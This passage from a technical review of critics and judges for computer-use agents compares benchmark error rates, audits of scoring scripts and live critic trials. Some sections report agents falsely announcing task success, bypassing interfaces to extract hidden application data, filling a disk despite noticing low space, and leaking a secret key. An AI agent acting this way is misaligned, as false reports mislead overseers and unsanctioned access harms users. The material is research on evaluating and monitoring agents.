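| GUI-Owl-7B | SE-WSM | 58.1% | 13.2% | 73.8% |
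| Shang and colleagues | Their own | 81.3% | 12.2% | 26.1% |

The effect of the prompt is clearest for Qwen3.6-27B. With the OpenCUA prompt, it accepts 95.1% of the good steps but catches only 36.6% of the bad ones. With the SE-WSM prompt, it accepts 69.8% of the good steps and catches 72.0% of the bad ones. Its overall agreement with the human labels changes by 3.5 points, while false alarms increase sixfold and missed errors fall by more than half.

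For the ten models with results for both prompts, overall agreement differed by at most 5.2 points between the prompts, but the missed-error rate differed by at least 18 points for eight of the models.

*CUARewardBench* offers a plausible explanation. A critic that can't see what happened later will accept a bad step that looks reasonable in isolation, and a critic with a list of faults to look for will find more of them. But the two prompts differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing later screens from that of the extra questions. The explanation also fails for GUI-Owl-7B, GUI-Owl-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which became more lenient with the SE-WSM prompt, while six of the ten models became stricter. A developer therefore can't tell from reading a prompt whether it will make a given model stricter or more lenient.

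With the repair rate of 50% and spoil rate of 20% from the earlier illustration, a critic with GPT-5's first pair of error rates helps any agent that errs on more than about 5% of its steps. With the second pair, it helps only agents that err on more than 14%, even though the two versions differ by less than three points in overall agreement.

Any rule that turns a score into a verdict has a similar effect. Shang and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.4 to separate good steps from bad. When they added the scores for the action and its subgoal with equal weight instead of multiplying them, false alarms fell from 12.2% to 2.8% and missed errors rose from 26.1% to 46.5%.

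To make use of the disagreement between prompts, *CUARewardBench* combines three critics (Qwen2.5-VL-32B with one prompt and GLM-4.5V, a larger open-weight model, with both) and accepts a verdict only when all three agree. In the 2025 version of the paper, 81.7% of the ensemble's approvals and 85.1% of its objections were right. The version at the ICML conference in 2026 reports 83.1% and 86.2%. The 2025 rates imply that the ensemble gave a verdict on only 156 of the 346 steps. Of the 164 bad steps, it objected to 40, approved 20 and left 104 undecided. That may suit someone filtering a large pool of training data, who can discard the undecided steps, but it would leave an agent that needs live guidance without advice most of the time.

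### Every step of 278 runs

CUAStepBench covers 177 applications on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web. Wan and colleagues count 5,634 labelled steps, including about 500 errors. Under their rule, a detour is not an error if the agent recovers from it.

To select difficult runs, they had an early version of SeekJudge, built on larger models, assess a pool of candidates, and kept those it could not confidently judge a success or a failure. This also removed any runs that this version confidently misjudged, which could make SeekJudge look better than it is in comparisons with other critics.

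*CUARewardBench* and CUAStepBench define the positive class in opposite ways, so their recall and precision figures are not directly comparable. On *CUARewardBench*, the positive class is a good step. High recall there means few false alarms, and precision is the share of the critic's approvals that are right. On CUAStepBench, the positive class is an error step, as SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* specifies. High recall there means few missed errors, and precision is the share of the critic's objections that are right. A lenient critic can therefore have high recall on *CUARewardBench* even if it misses many errors.

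The main score on CUAStepBench is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. The next table restates the results of Wan et al. and Shang et al. The false-alarm column is calculated assuming exactly 500 errors among the 5,634 steps.

| Critic | F1 for errors | Missed errors | Objections that are wrong | False alarms (share of good steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 45.7 | 57% | 51% | about 4% |
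| Shang and colleagues, with Qwen3.6-27B | 39.9 | 43% | 69% | about 13% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 38.0 | 67% | 56% | about 4% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 37.9 | 69% | 51% | about 3% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.2 | 87% | 33% | under 1% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.5 | 86% | 83% | about 7% |
| Objecting to every step | about 16 | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The best critic misses more than half of the errors, and half of its objections are wrong. Critics that run on a single open-weight model have F1 scores below 40. The lowest scorer does no better than a critic that objects to every step. CUAJudge and OS-Themis were at a disadvantage because they judge whole trajectories, and Wan and colleagues obtained step verdicts from them by adding SeekJudge's step prompt.

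F1, like overall agreement, does not show which type of error a critic makes. Although SeekJudge-9B and the method of Shang and colleagues are only two F1 points apart, SeekJudge-9B catches about 165 errors over the whole benchmark and raises about 205 false alarms, while the other method catches about 285 and raises about 650. The method of Shang and colleagues has an overall accuracy of about 85%, lower than the 91% a critic would get by approving every step.

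This method is the only one with step results on both benchmarks under its own procedure. Its false-alarm rate is almost the same on CUARewardBench (12%) and CUAStepBench (about 13%), but the share of its objections that are right falls from 84% to 31%. Most of the drop occurs because a smaller share of the steps in CUAStepBench are wrong. Even with its error rates from CUARewardBench, only 37% of its objections on CUAStepBench would have been right. The rest of the drop comes from a higher rate of missed errors, which rises from 26% to 43%.

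Outsiders can submit results to the leaderboard if they publish every model call and cover all 278 tasks. According to its instructions, every row so far is based on SeekJudge's own logs.

### Leniency towards unfinished tasks

Critics on CUAStepBench err mostly by missing errors. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of trajectory judges, found the same tendency. It tested 27 models on 1,019 complete trajectories from the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu, 43% of them successful. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions for the whole run, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

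The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. But across all judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two thirds of all mistakes and was every judge's most frequent mistake. Typically, the agent ended the run by announcing a success it had not achieved. A step-level critic that approves such an announcement has missed a bad step.

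Sun and colleagues also assembled 284 harder cases, 70% of them failures. Most were runs on which their human annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every run. It accepted 30% of the failed runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 55% and Qwen3-VL-30B nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 rejected 77% of the failed runs, more than any other judge, but it also rejected 70% of the successful ones.

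The judges' mistakes seem to come from relying more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. When Sun and colleagues removed the written thoughts and actions, accuracy dropped by 7.2 points and 23% of verdicts changed. Showing three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Some verdicts changed, but no more than when the same judge was rerun on the same input, which changed 6% to 9% of them at a moderately random setting. The prompt already included a warning that the agent's history might wrongly claim success.

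Accuracy fell without the text, so the text is at least partly useful. The last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed several pages ago, especially on websites. Most of the useful text was the record of actions. Removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which gives some support to Lee and colleagues' decision to hide the agent's stated intent in part of their critic's training data.

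Combining several judges helped little, because they tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three scored about a point higher than the best single judge. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of trajectories, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

Sun and colleagues found no trend in accuracy as they varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen, but Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots from the same run make verdicts worse. In the latter test, precision fell from 56% to 45% as screenshots accumulated while recall rose slightly, so the judge was accepting more failed runs. Blank images of the same size did not have this effect. Both findings could be right, because Wan and colleagues tested one small model on hard cases where a single screenshot was enough to judge the run, while Sun and colleagues tested a range of models that could also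 rely on the text.

### Reading a change on the screen

A critic that judges an executed step has to understand what the action did. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested this ability separately in *Desktop-Delta Bench*. They recorded people doing office work on a Linux desktop and gave eight models pairs of screenshots, one from just before an action and one from shortly after. The models had to identify which of five kinds of action had occurred and give details, such as where the click landed or which keys the person pressed. Reviewers had kept only the 1,550 of 2,732 pairs in which the screenshots supported a single defensible answer.

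The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, recognised clicks with an F1 of 0.96 and typed text with 0.93. It scored 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolling and 0.66 for keyboard commands. It named the exact keys in only 46% of the keyboard cases. The four open-weight models averaged an F1 of 0.55 across the five action types, compared with 0.77 for the four closed models.

These weaknesses matter for ordinary tasks. In the spreadsheet run, a drag fills the column and a keyboard command saves the file. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

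In a second test, the models put three shuffled screenshots from one recording into chronological order. The best model got the whole order right 65% of the time. In some sets, one screenshot came from a different recording. Claude Opus 4.8 identified that screenshot in up to 97% of these sets, but it got both the screenshot and the order right in only about half of them.

Both tests differ somewhat from a critic's job. A critic usually receives the action and sees the screenshots in order, so it only has to check whether the action worked, without guessing what it was. Some set-ups do require guessing, such as the SE-WSM prompt, which has models infer the agent's actions from consecutive screenshots. *CUARewardBench* analyzes 53 mistakes that GLM-4.5V made with this prompt when judging whole runs. Nine came from misreading an action, as when the agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box and the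 model concluded that it hadn't.

Visual mistakes accounted for another 16. In one run, the agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the model failed to detect the error. Faulty reasoning was the largest group, with 19. Eight mistakes came from gaps in software knowledge, such as accepting a magnified screen when the user had asked for larger text, which is a separate setting in Ubuntu. In the last case, the user wanted an image compressed to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size.

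Better reading of screenshots seems to improve step verdicts. When Wan and colleagues let the large-model version of SeekJudge return to individual screenshots with specific questions, its F1 for error steps rose from 38.7 to 45.7.

### Limits of the labels

An agent often has several good next actions. To fill the column in the spreadsheet, it could drag the fill handle, double-click it or enter a formula. Both step benchmarks label only the action that the agent took, so they don't penalise a critic for preferring another one. But they also can't test whether the critic would rank a good candidate above a bad one, which best-of-N requires. OS-Critic Bench, the test set used in *OS-Oracle*, comes closer to testing this because it labels 738 candidate actions that were never carried out.

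The labels are uncertain. In the study by Sun and colleagues, even on the simple question of whether the agent completed the task, all three annotators agreed for only 75% of trajectories. Wan and colleagues had an independent expert judge all 278 of their runs without seeing the labels, and the expert matched the final verdict on 80.9%. They give no such figure for steps, so nobody knows what F1 a careful person would reach on CUAStepBench. Mistakes in the labels matter because errors are scarce. If annotators had overlooked a problem in just 2% of the steps they marked as good, there would be about 100 unlabelled errors. A critic that found them would be marked as raising 100 false alarms, while the best critic on the benchmark has only about 225 in total.

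Neither benchmark measures how well a critic would do on an ordinary run. The key steps in *CUARewardBench* are unusually consequential and deceptive, and nearly half are bad. The runs in CUAStepBench have a more natural mix of steps, but they come from tasks that confused an earlier version of one of the critics tested. The agents that produced the runs in *CUARewardBench* completed at most about half of OSWorld's tasks, whereas Pillai and colleagues report that the best agents passed 85% on OSWorld's revised version by July 2026. A critic's objections to stronger agents could be wrong more often than these scores suggest, because those agents make fewer errors and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

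None of the tests described here gave a critic's verdicts to an agent, so they can measure the critic's false-alarm and missed-error rates but not the repair and spoil rates. Correct objections also differ in value. Some of the bad steps in *CUARewardBench* come from runs that succeeded anyway. A critic gets full credit for catching these steps, even though catching them during the run might have saved time but couldn't have changed the result.

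## Audits of the end-task scores

Studies of critics report whether an agent's task success rate went up or down, usually without checking that the tasks were scored correctly. The scripts that score them also make errors, and they record almost nothing of what happened during a run. When a critic's judgment differs from the score, the critic may therefore be right.

### What a script checks

Each OSWorld task has its own script, called an evaluation function, which compares part of the final state with a target. That part may be a saved file, a browser setting or the address of an open web page. The spreadsheet run would pass with or without the stray click on "Activities". It would also pass if the agent had filled the column with a Python script. Epoch AI inspected every task and estimated that 15% need only a terminal, and that in another 30% commands and scripts can replace much of the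 clicking.

The comparison can be too strict or too lax. In one task, the user asks for rental cars in Boston "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the function also requires pickup and return at noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out a little because the cells of a spreadsheet are too big. The function checks only that the zoom level has fallen from 260%, so an unreadable 10% would pass. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks.

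Those errors remained after a major repair. XLANG Lab, the team behind OSWorld, had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their release in 2024. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people then spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems. Repairs make the scores more accurate but harder to compare over time. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test computer. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% on Anthropic's revised version of that software, up from 79.6% in an earlier report.

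### Correct work that scripts reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI judges labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the AI judges disagreed. The benchmarks were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 16 of those 23 the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible in the environment provided.

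| Benchmark | Failures audited | Script rejected a valid result | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with visual tasks) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The overall rate also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% to 20% across the four sets of labels.

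Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on all 361 OSWorld tasks. Its success rate according to the scoring scripts was 55.9%. Two researchers agreed that 34 of the recorded failures were successes, which would raise the rate to about 65%. In one case, the agent had switched Chrome to Korean with shell commands instead of clicks. In another, it had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", a spelling missing from the script's list of accepted names.

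About a fifth of this agent's recorded failures were therefore wrong. The share is likely to grow as agents improve, because real failures become rarer but the faulty scripts remain. For an agent that scores 85%, serious errors in 10% of tasks could account for much of the remaining 15%.

Successes wrongly scored as failures are unlikely on their own to hide a critic's benefit. In the audit by Cui and colleagues, the scripts missed 34 of 236 real successes, or 14%. If they missed the same share with and without a critic, a true gain of five points would be measured as 4.3 points. The risk is greater when the critic changes how the agent works. For instance, it might steer the agent from a dozen clicks to one reliable shell command that the script marks as a failure, which would lower the score even though the steps had improved. The audits show that scripts reject valid alternatives, but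 they didn't compare an agent with and without a critic, so this effect on comparisons is an inference.

A benchmark can also penalise a step that a careful critic would approve. WebTailBench, a set of web tasks from Microsoft, used to mark agents down for stopping at a customer-details page, even if they could continue only by inventing personal information. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) changed the rule so that stopping there counts as success. It also reports separate scores for intermediate steps and final states. Its 9-billion-parameter agent took the right intermediate steps in 64.5% of tasks but reached the right final state in 32.3%.

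### What the genuine failures consist of

Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 genuine failures. The most common, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Problems with feedback, which included these repeated actions, stopping too early and failing to verify the result, accounted for 39% of the failures. Planning problems, such as ignoring part of the instruction or cycling through the same steps without progress, accounted for 35%. Errors in carrying out actions made up 14%, and only nine runs failed because the agent chose the wrong coordinates or control.

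This suggests one reason why a more accurate critic might not raise the success rate. Getting much better at spotting misplaced clicks could address only about 7% of these failures, while detecting that nothing has changed on the screen would address about 30%. The exact shares are uncertain because the two AI judges agreed only moderately on the causes.

### Credit for part of a task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's benchmark of 108 much longer tasks, gives partial credit as well as a pass or fail. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Scripts, with some help from AI judges, compare the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints, and a task counts as fully completed only if all of them pass. These were the leading results in mid-2026:

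| Agent | Average partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 49.1% | 13.9% |

The last three agents have almost the same partial score, but their completion rates differ by up to 5.5 points, or six tasks. Unfinished tasks also typically lack more than one checkpoint. For the agent in the first row, their average score is about 43%. A critic could improve many of these runs considerably without finishing any of them.

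Newer results don't always include both a partial score and a completion rate. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 62.6% for an OpenAI model with no published completion rate. Alibaba reports a partial score of 52.3% and a completion rate of 19.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Partial credit on *OSWorld 2.0* still depends only on the final state. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's steps. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones in the same task. Annotators produced 67,264 labels recording the subgoal a step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Wang and colleagues used these labels to choose an AI judge, which then scored new agents. A task counts as completed if the agent completes every feasible subgoal.

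Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks in *OSWorld-Pro*, compared with 83.4% in OSWorld. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks, the gap shows that *OSWorld-Pro* is harder, not that OSWorld's scripts overlook errors in 8% of runs. The step data are more informative about how good steps relate to finished tasks.

| Agent | Steps that make progress | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks completed | Steps per completed subgoal |
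|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 77.7% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.5% | 89.2% | 76.4% | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 85.6% | 75.7% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 93.1% | 74.8% | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80.0% | 54.9% | 32.1% | 6.3 |

Qwen 3.8 27B makes progress on a slightly larger share of its steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it completes fewer than half as many tasks. An agent can work well for most of a run and then get stuck or stop too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol completes more subgoals than Opus 5 but no more tasks, because its missed subgoals are spread over more tasks.

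The first column is the least reliable. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and it was nearly as accurate as a human reviewer at deciding whether an agent had completed a subgoal, but clearly worse at deciding whether a single step had made progress. The scoring rule also counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it, so an agent that later undid the work would keep the credit.

In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A critic that objected to those steps would have been right, but it couldn't have raised the run's success score.

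### Damage and luck

A script that inspects one file doesn't detect what the agent did to the rest of the computer. *OSWorld 2.0* adds separate checks for side effects to some of its tasks. One agent noticed that the disk had about 398 MB left, but downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. In the benchmark's example of a hidden leak, an agent uploads a software project successfully but exposes a secret key stored in one of the files. A good critic would flag both actions, but an agent that stopped in response might fail a task that it would otherwise have passed.

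In 216 runs, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. These figures include failed runs, and a bypass isn't always harmful, so they don't show how often agents cause damage in runs scored as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a related problem in agents that call software tools. It tested three models and found that following rules and reporting honestly were separate from success, so a success rate doesn't measure either.

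A run can also succeed by luck. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on OSWorld tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It solved about 42% in some runs but not others, so the result for those tasks depended on which run was scored.

Scores also depend partly on lucky guesses about which result the script accepts. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria, the GPT-5 agent's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent that picks one without asking may pass, and a critic that flags the guess would then disagree with the score.

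These experiments measure how much results vary, but not how many passing runs contain a serious mistake that happened to do no harm. Clearly undeserved passes seem rare. Cui and colleagues reviewed all of their agents' runs that the scripts had passed and found no wrong verdicts. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their audit could not have found undeserved passes.

### Step limits

Benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, and that limit can change the score a great deal. In XLANG Lab's tests, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on OSWorld depending on the limit. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with 150 steps as with 500. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 13% in one table and 4.6% in another. The estimated cost is also less than half as high in the second table, probably because of a smaller step limit. GPT-5.5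 scores 13% in both, so it ties with Opus 4.7 in the first table and leads by eight points in the second.

The effect of a step limit also depends on how a step is defined. When Opus 4.8 could combine several actions in one step, it averaged 482 actions in 103 steps. A 500-step limit is much looser for that agent than for one that can take only one action per step.

A tight limit could penalise an agent for checking its work. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the limit is 15. If a critic makes the agent check the result after every third step, the run needs 16 steps and fails, although every step is sensible. The tests above show that limits affect scores, but they didn't measure how many of the runs that failed because of a limit had used their steps on checking.

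With generous step limits, agents seem more likely to stop too early. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often failed because they submitted work without verifying it, and that they devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair. GPT-5.5 used an average of 95 of the 500 steps allowed, so it had ample room for checks.

### How much of a difference is noise

Even a perfect script gives a noisy success rate. If an agent completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is

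$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 tasks and a 40% success rate, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so a difference of one or two points between methods is little evidence that one is better.

The formula treats the 100 tasks as a random sample of all the tasks the agent might face. Comparisons are more precise when two methods attempt the same tasks, because an easy or hard selection affects both scores. Suppose an agent always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. It still averages 40%, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so a gain of two points could still easily be due to chance.

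Measured variation is of a similar size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. Scores still varied when the model always chose its most likely next word. In the tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate from 70.2% to 67.5%.

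Several score gaps between the agents above are no larger than this. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 scores 20.6% and Opus 4.7 scores 18.2% when both can combine actions, a difference of less than three tasks.

A better comparison looks at which tasks changed. Suppose a critic turns 11 failures into successes and nine successes into failures. The net gain is two points, but a split of 11 to 9 is what one would expect from coin flips. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use for such comparisons, makes this precise. With *b* gains and *c* losses, it calculates

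$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The result here is 0.2, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. To reach it with 20 changed tasks, the critic would need at least 15 gains and at most five losses, a net improvement of ten points.

Repeated runs make smaller effects detectable, but they are expensive. In the example with 20 uncertain tasks, a researcher would need about 20 full runs of the benchmark with each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points. Running Opus 4.8 once through *OSWorld 2.0*, with several actions per step, costs about $7,800. At that price, 20 runs with a critic and 20 without would cost more than $300,000, not counting the cost of the critic.

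## Live trials in which a critic guides the agent during the task

In a live trial, a critic judges an agent's steps while the agent works through a benchmark, and researchers compare the task success rate with and without the critic. Critics have raised the success rate in some trials and lowered it in others, and sometimes the same critic has done both. GUI-Critic-R1, an open critic for phone tasks, raised one agent's success rate on a phone benchmark by about five points and lowered another's by more than four.

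### Rejecting a step or choosing among several

Most of these trials use pre-execution critics. The procedure in *OS-Oracle* has three stages:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
2. The critic receives the user's instruction, the list of earlier actions, the current screenshot and the proposed action. It writes a short critique and then answers yes or no to a fixed question, whether the action contributes to completing the task.
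3. If the answer is yes, the computer carries out the action. If it is no, the agent has to propose an alternative. After at most three attempts, the run continues.

A rejected proposal never reaches the computer, so it costs only time and computation.

In best-of-N, the agent proposes several candidate actions at every step and the critic only ranks them. Reward models such as Web-Shepherd, which scores the actions of web agents, suit best-of-N because they return a number. The agent has to carry out one of the candidates even if all are bad, whereas a critic that can reject actions lets the agent try again. But false alarms do less damage in best-of-N, as the theory section explained.

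Rejecting a good action can also do damage because the retry isn't independent of the first attempt. The agent knows that its first choice was rejected and has to find something else. If that choice was to drag the fill handle in the spreadsheet, some alternatives are just as good, but many are worse. If retries were independent, rejecting a good action would do little damage. Suppose an agent proposes a good action 90% of the time, and a critic rejects 14% of good actions and 31% of bad ones. With up to three independent attempts, the share of good actions carried out would rise to about 92%, even though the critic is weak.

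Selection can also happen after the runs are finished. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies best-of-N to whole runs, on the grounds that a single run is brittle and small errors compound. This avoids interruptions, but the agent has to do the task several times, which is impractical if the task is to place an order.

### Training a critic on manufactured mistakes

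Critics need examples of bad steps, and these are scarce. Public recordings of computer use mostly show people doing things correctly, and a failed run doesn't reveal which step was at fault. *OS-Oracle* therefore starts from correct steps in seven existing datasets and turns them into four kinds of error:

- **Failed operations.** The agent types before clicking on the text field, repeats a click that has already worked, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
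- **Poor recovery.** The next screen comes from a different run that had reached a similar point, so it looks like an unexpected result. Every action except going back then counts as an error.
- **Wrong time to stop.** The agent declares an unfinished task complete, or carries on after finishing.
- **Wrong element.** The type of action is right, but it lands on a different button or field on the same screen.

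The result is about 163,000 good examples and 151,000 bad ones, of which 58% come from phones, 23% from desktops and 19% from the web. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote an explanation for each. For the bad examples, it received the type of error and its cause, so it didn't have to find the mistake itself. The researchers discarded examples where GPT-4o disagreed with the label.

Training on manufactured errors produced a more accurate critic than training on errors that GPT-4o had identified. The researchers trained two critics on the same 50,000 good examples, adding 50,000 manufactured errors for one and 50,000 errors identified by GPT-4o for the other. The first was right on 60.0% of the test cases and the second on 55.4%. The base model scored 58.3%, so training on GPT-4o's labels made it less accurate.

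The rules for making errors are crude in places. On a desktop, an agent can recover in ways other than going back. In the spreadsheet run, the agent closed the window overview by pressing Esc, which would presumably count as an error under the second rule.

The critic, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is first trained to reproduce the explanations and verdicts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewards it for correct verdicts. During this second stage, the researchers noticed critiques that contradicted their own verdicts. In one, the critic argued that clicking "Get started" in an audio recorder was a mistake, but then answered yes when asked whether the click contributed to the task.

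To prevent this, they added a reward for consistency. A program counts approving words such as "valid" and disapproving ones such as "incorrect" in the critique, and a small language model decides when the count is tied. The critic earns the reward if the critique and the verdict point the same way. The total reward is

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

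In a comparison of the two training methods, the extra reward raised consistency from 90.5% to 99.6%, while the accuracy of the verdicts fell slightly, from 66.1% to 65.3%. The reward made the critiques more usable for an agent that reads them.

OS-Critic Bench tests such critics on 738 actions proposed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B (438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on websites). Human experts labeled an action good if it would advance the task, even if it differed from what the person in the original recording did. About half met this standard. OS-Oracle-7B was right 68.0% of the time, about the same as GPT-5 (68.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.6%). GPT-4o scored 62.2% and GUI-Critic-R1 59.5%.

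These scores are modest for a test on which guessing would score about 50%. OS-Oracle-7B had an advantage because the test cases come from held-out parts of the datasets used to train it, as Lee and colleagues point out. It did best on phones (70.8%), which supplied most of its training examples, and worst on websites (62.2%).

### OS-Oracle in live runs

The live trials used two agents. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a small model specialised in computer use, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a much larger general-purpose model. *OS-Oracle* reports these success rates on OSWorld and on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks:

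| Agent and benchmark | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

OS-Oracle-7B helped in all four cases, but the gains with UI-TARS were small. The 1.8-point gain on OSWorld amounts to six or seven tasks, which is within the usual noise between runs. The gains with Qwen2.5-VL-72B were much larger, at 6.6 and 9.5 points.

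Two examples show how the critics differ. In one task, the agent had to save a picture as "export.jpg" and proposed pressing Ctrl+A to select the old file name. GPT-4o rejected this because the name was already selected, while OS-Oracle-7B approved it as a harmless step towards typing the new name. In the other, the user wanted a calendar event at 17:00, but the agent was about to press "OK" with the on-screen clock set to 18:00. GPT-4o approved the click, while OS-Oracle-7B objected.

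*OS-Oracle* attributes the small gains with UI-TARS to the agent's poor instruction following, which would keep it from making good use of a correct objection from the critic. Qwen2.5-VL-72B follows instructions better and therefore benefits more.

The explanation is plausible, but it isn't needed to account for the results. Suppose OS-Oracle-7B turned 7.6% of failures into successes and 12% of successes into failures for both agents. UI-TARS would gain less on OSWorld because it has many more successes to lose, and both agents' gains would be within about a tenth of a point of those in the table. UI-TARS must also have changed its behaviour in response to feedback, because GUI-Critic-R1 lowered its OSWorld score by five points, or about 18 tasks. A direct test of the explanation would count how often each agent replaced a rejected action with a better one, which the success rates don't show.

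### HiViG: a critic with a running history

HiViG, Lee and colleagues' system, pairs the agent with the pre-execution critic described earlier, which judges a screenshot with a marker drawn where the click would land. It also gives the agent a running history of the task.

Before the agent chooses its next action, the critic compares the previous screenshot with the current one to see whether the last action had any effect. It then updates a short summary of the agent's progress, adding the action only if it worked. The summary might record, for example, that the agent opened a folder and found it empty. The check informs the agent's next decision and is not used to reject actions.

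After the agent proposes an action, the same model judges it. If the verdict is bad, the critic names one of 12 kinds of error, predicts what the action would do and explains what the interface requires instead, such as clicking a text field before typing. The agent then revises its proposal once.

Lee and colleagues trained the critic, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, on 52,000 examples from successful runs. Of these, 20,000 train it to keep the history and 32,000 to judge actions, half of which are correct and half deliberately altered. A larger model wrote the explanations in the training data from the actual changes on the next screen. When the critic was trained on explanations written from predicted changes instead, the agent's success rate on a web benchmark fell from 25.3% to 20.8%.

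The live trials covered WebArenaLitev2 (154 web tasks), AndroidLab (138 phone tasks) and WindowsAgentArena (145 desktop tasks). The table gives all three results for Gemini-3-Flash, the stronger agent, and the average for Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Help during the run | Gemini, web | Gemini, phone | Gemini, Windows | Gemini, average | Qwen3-VL-32B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% | 31.0% |
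| Best of two, OpenCUA prompt | 29.9% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 41.0% | 32.4% |
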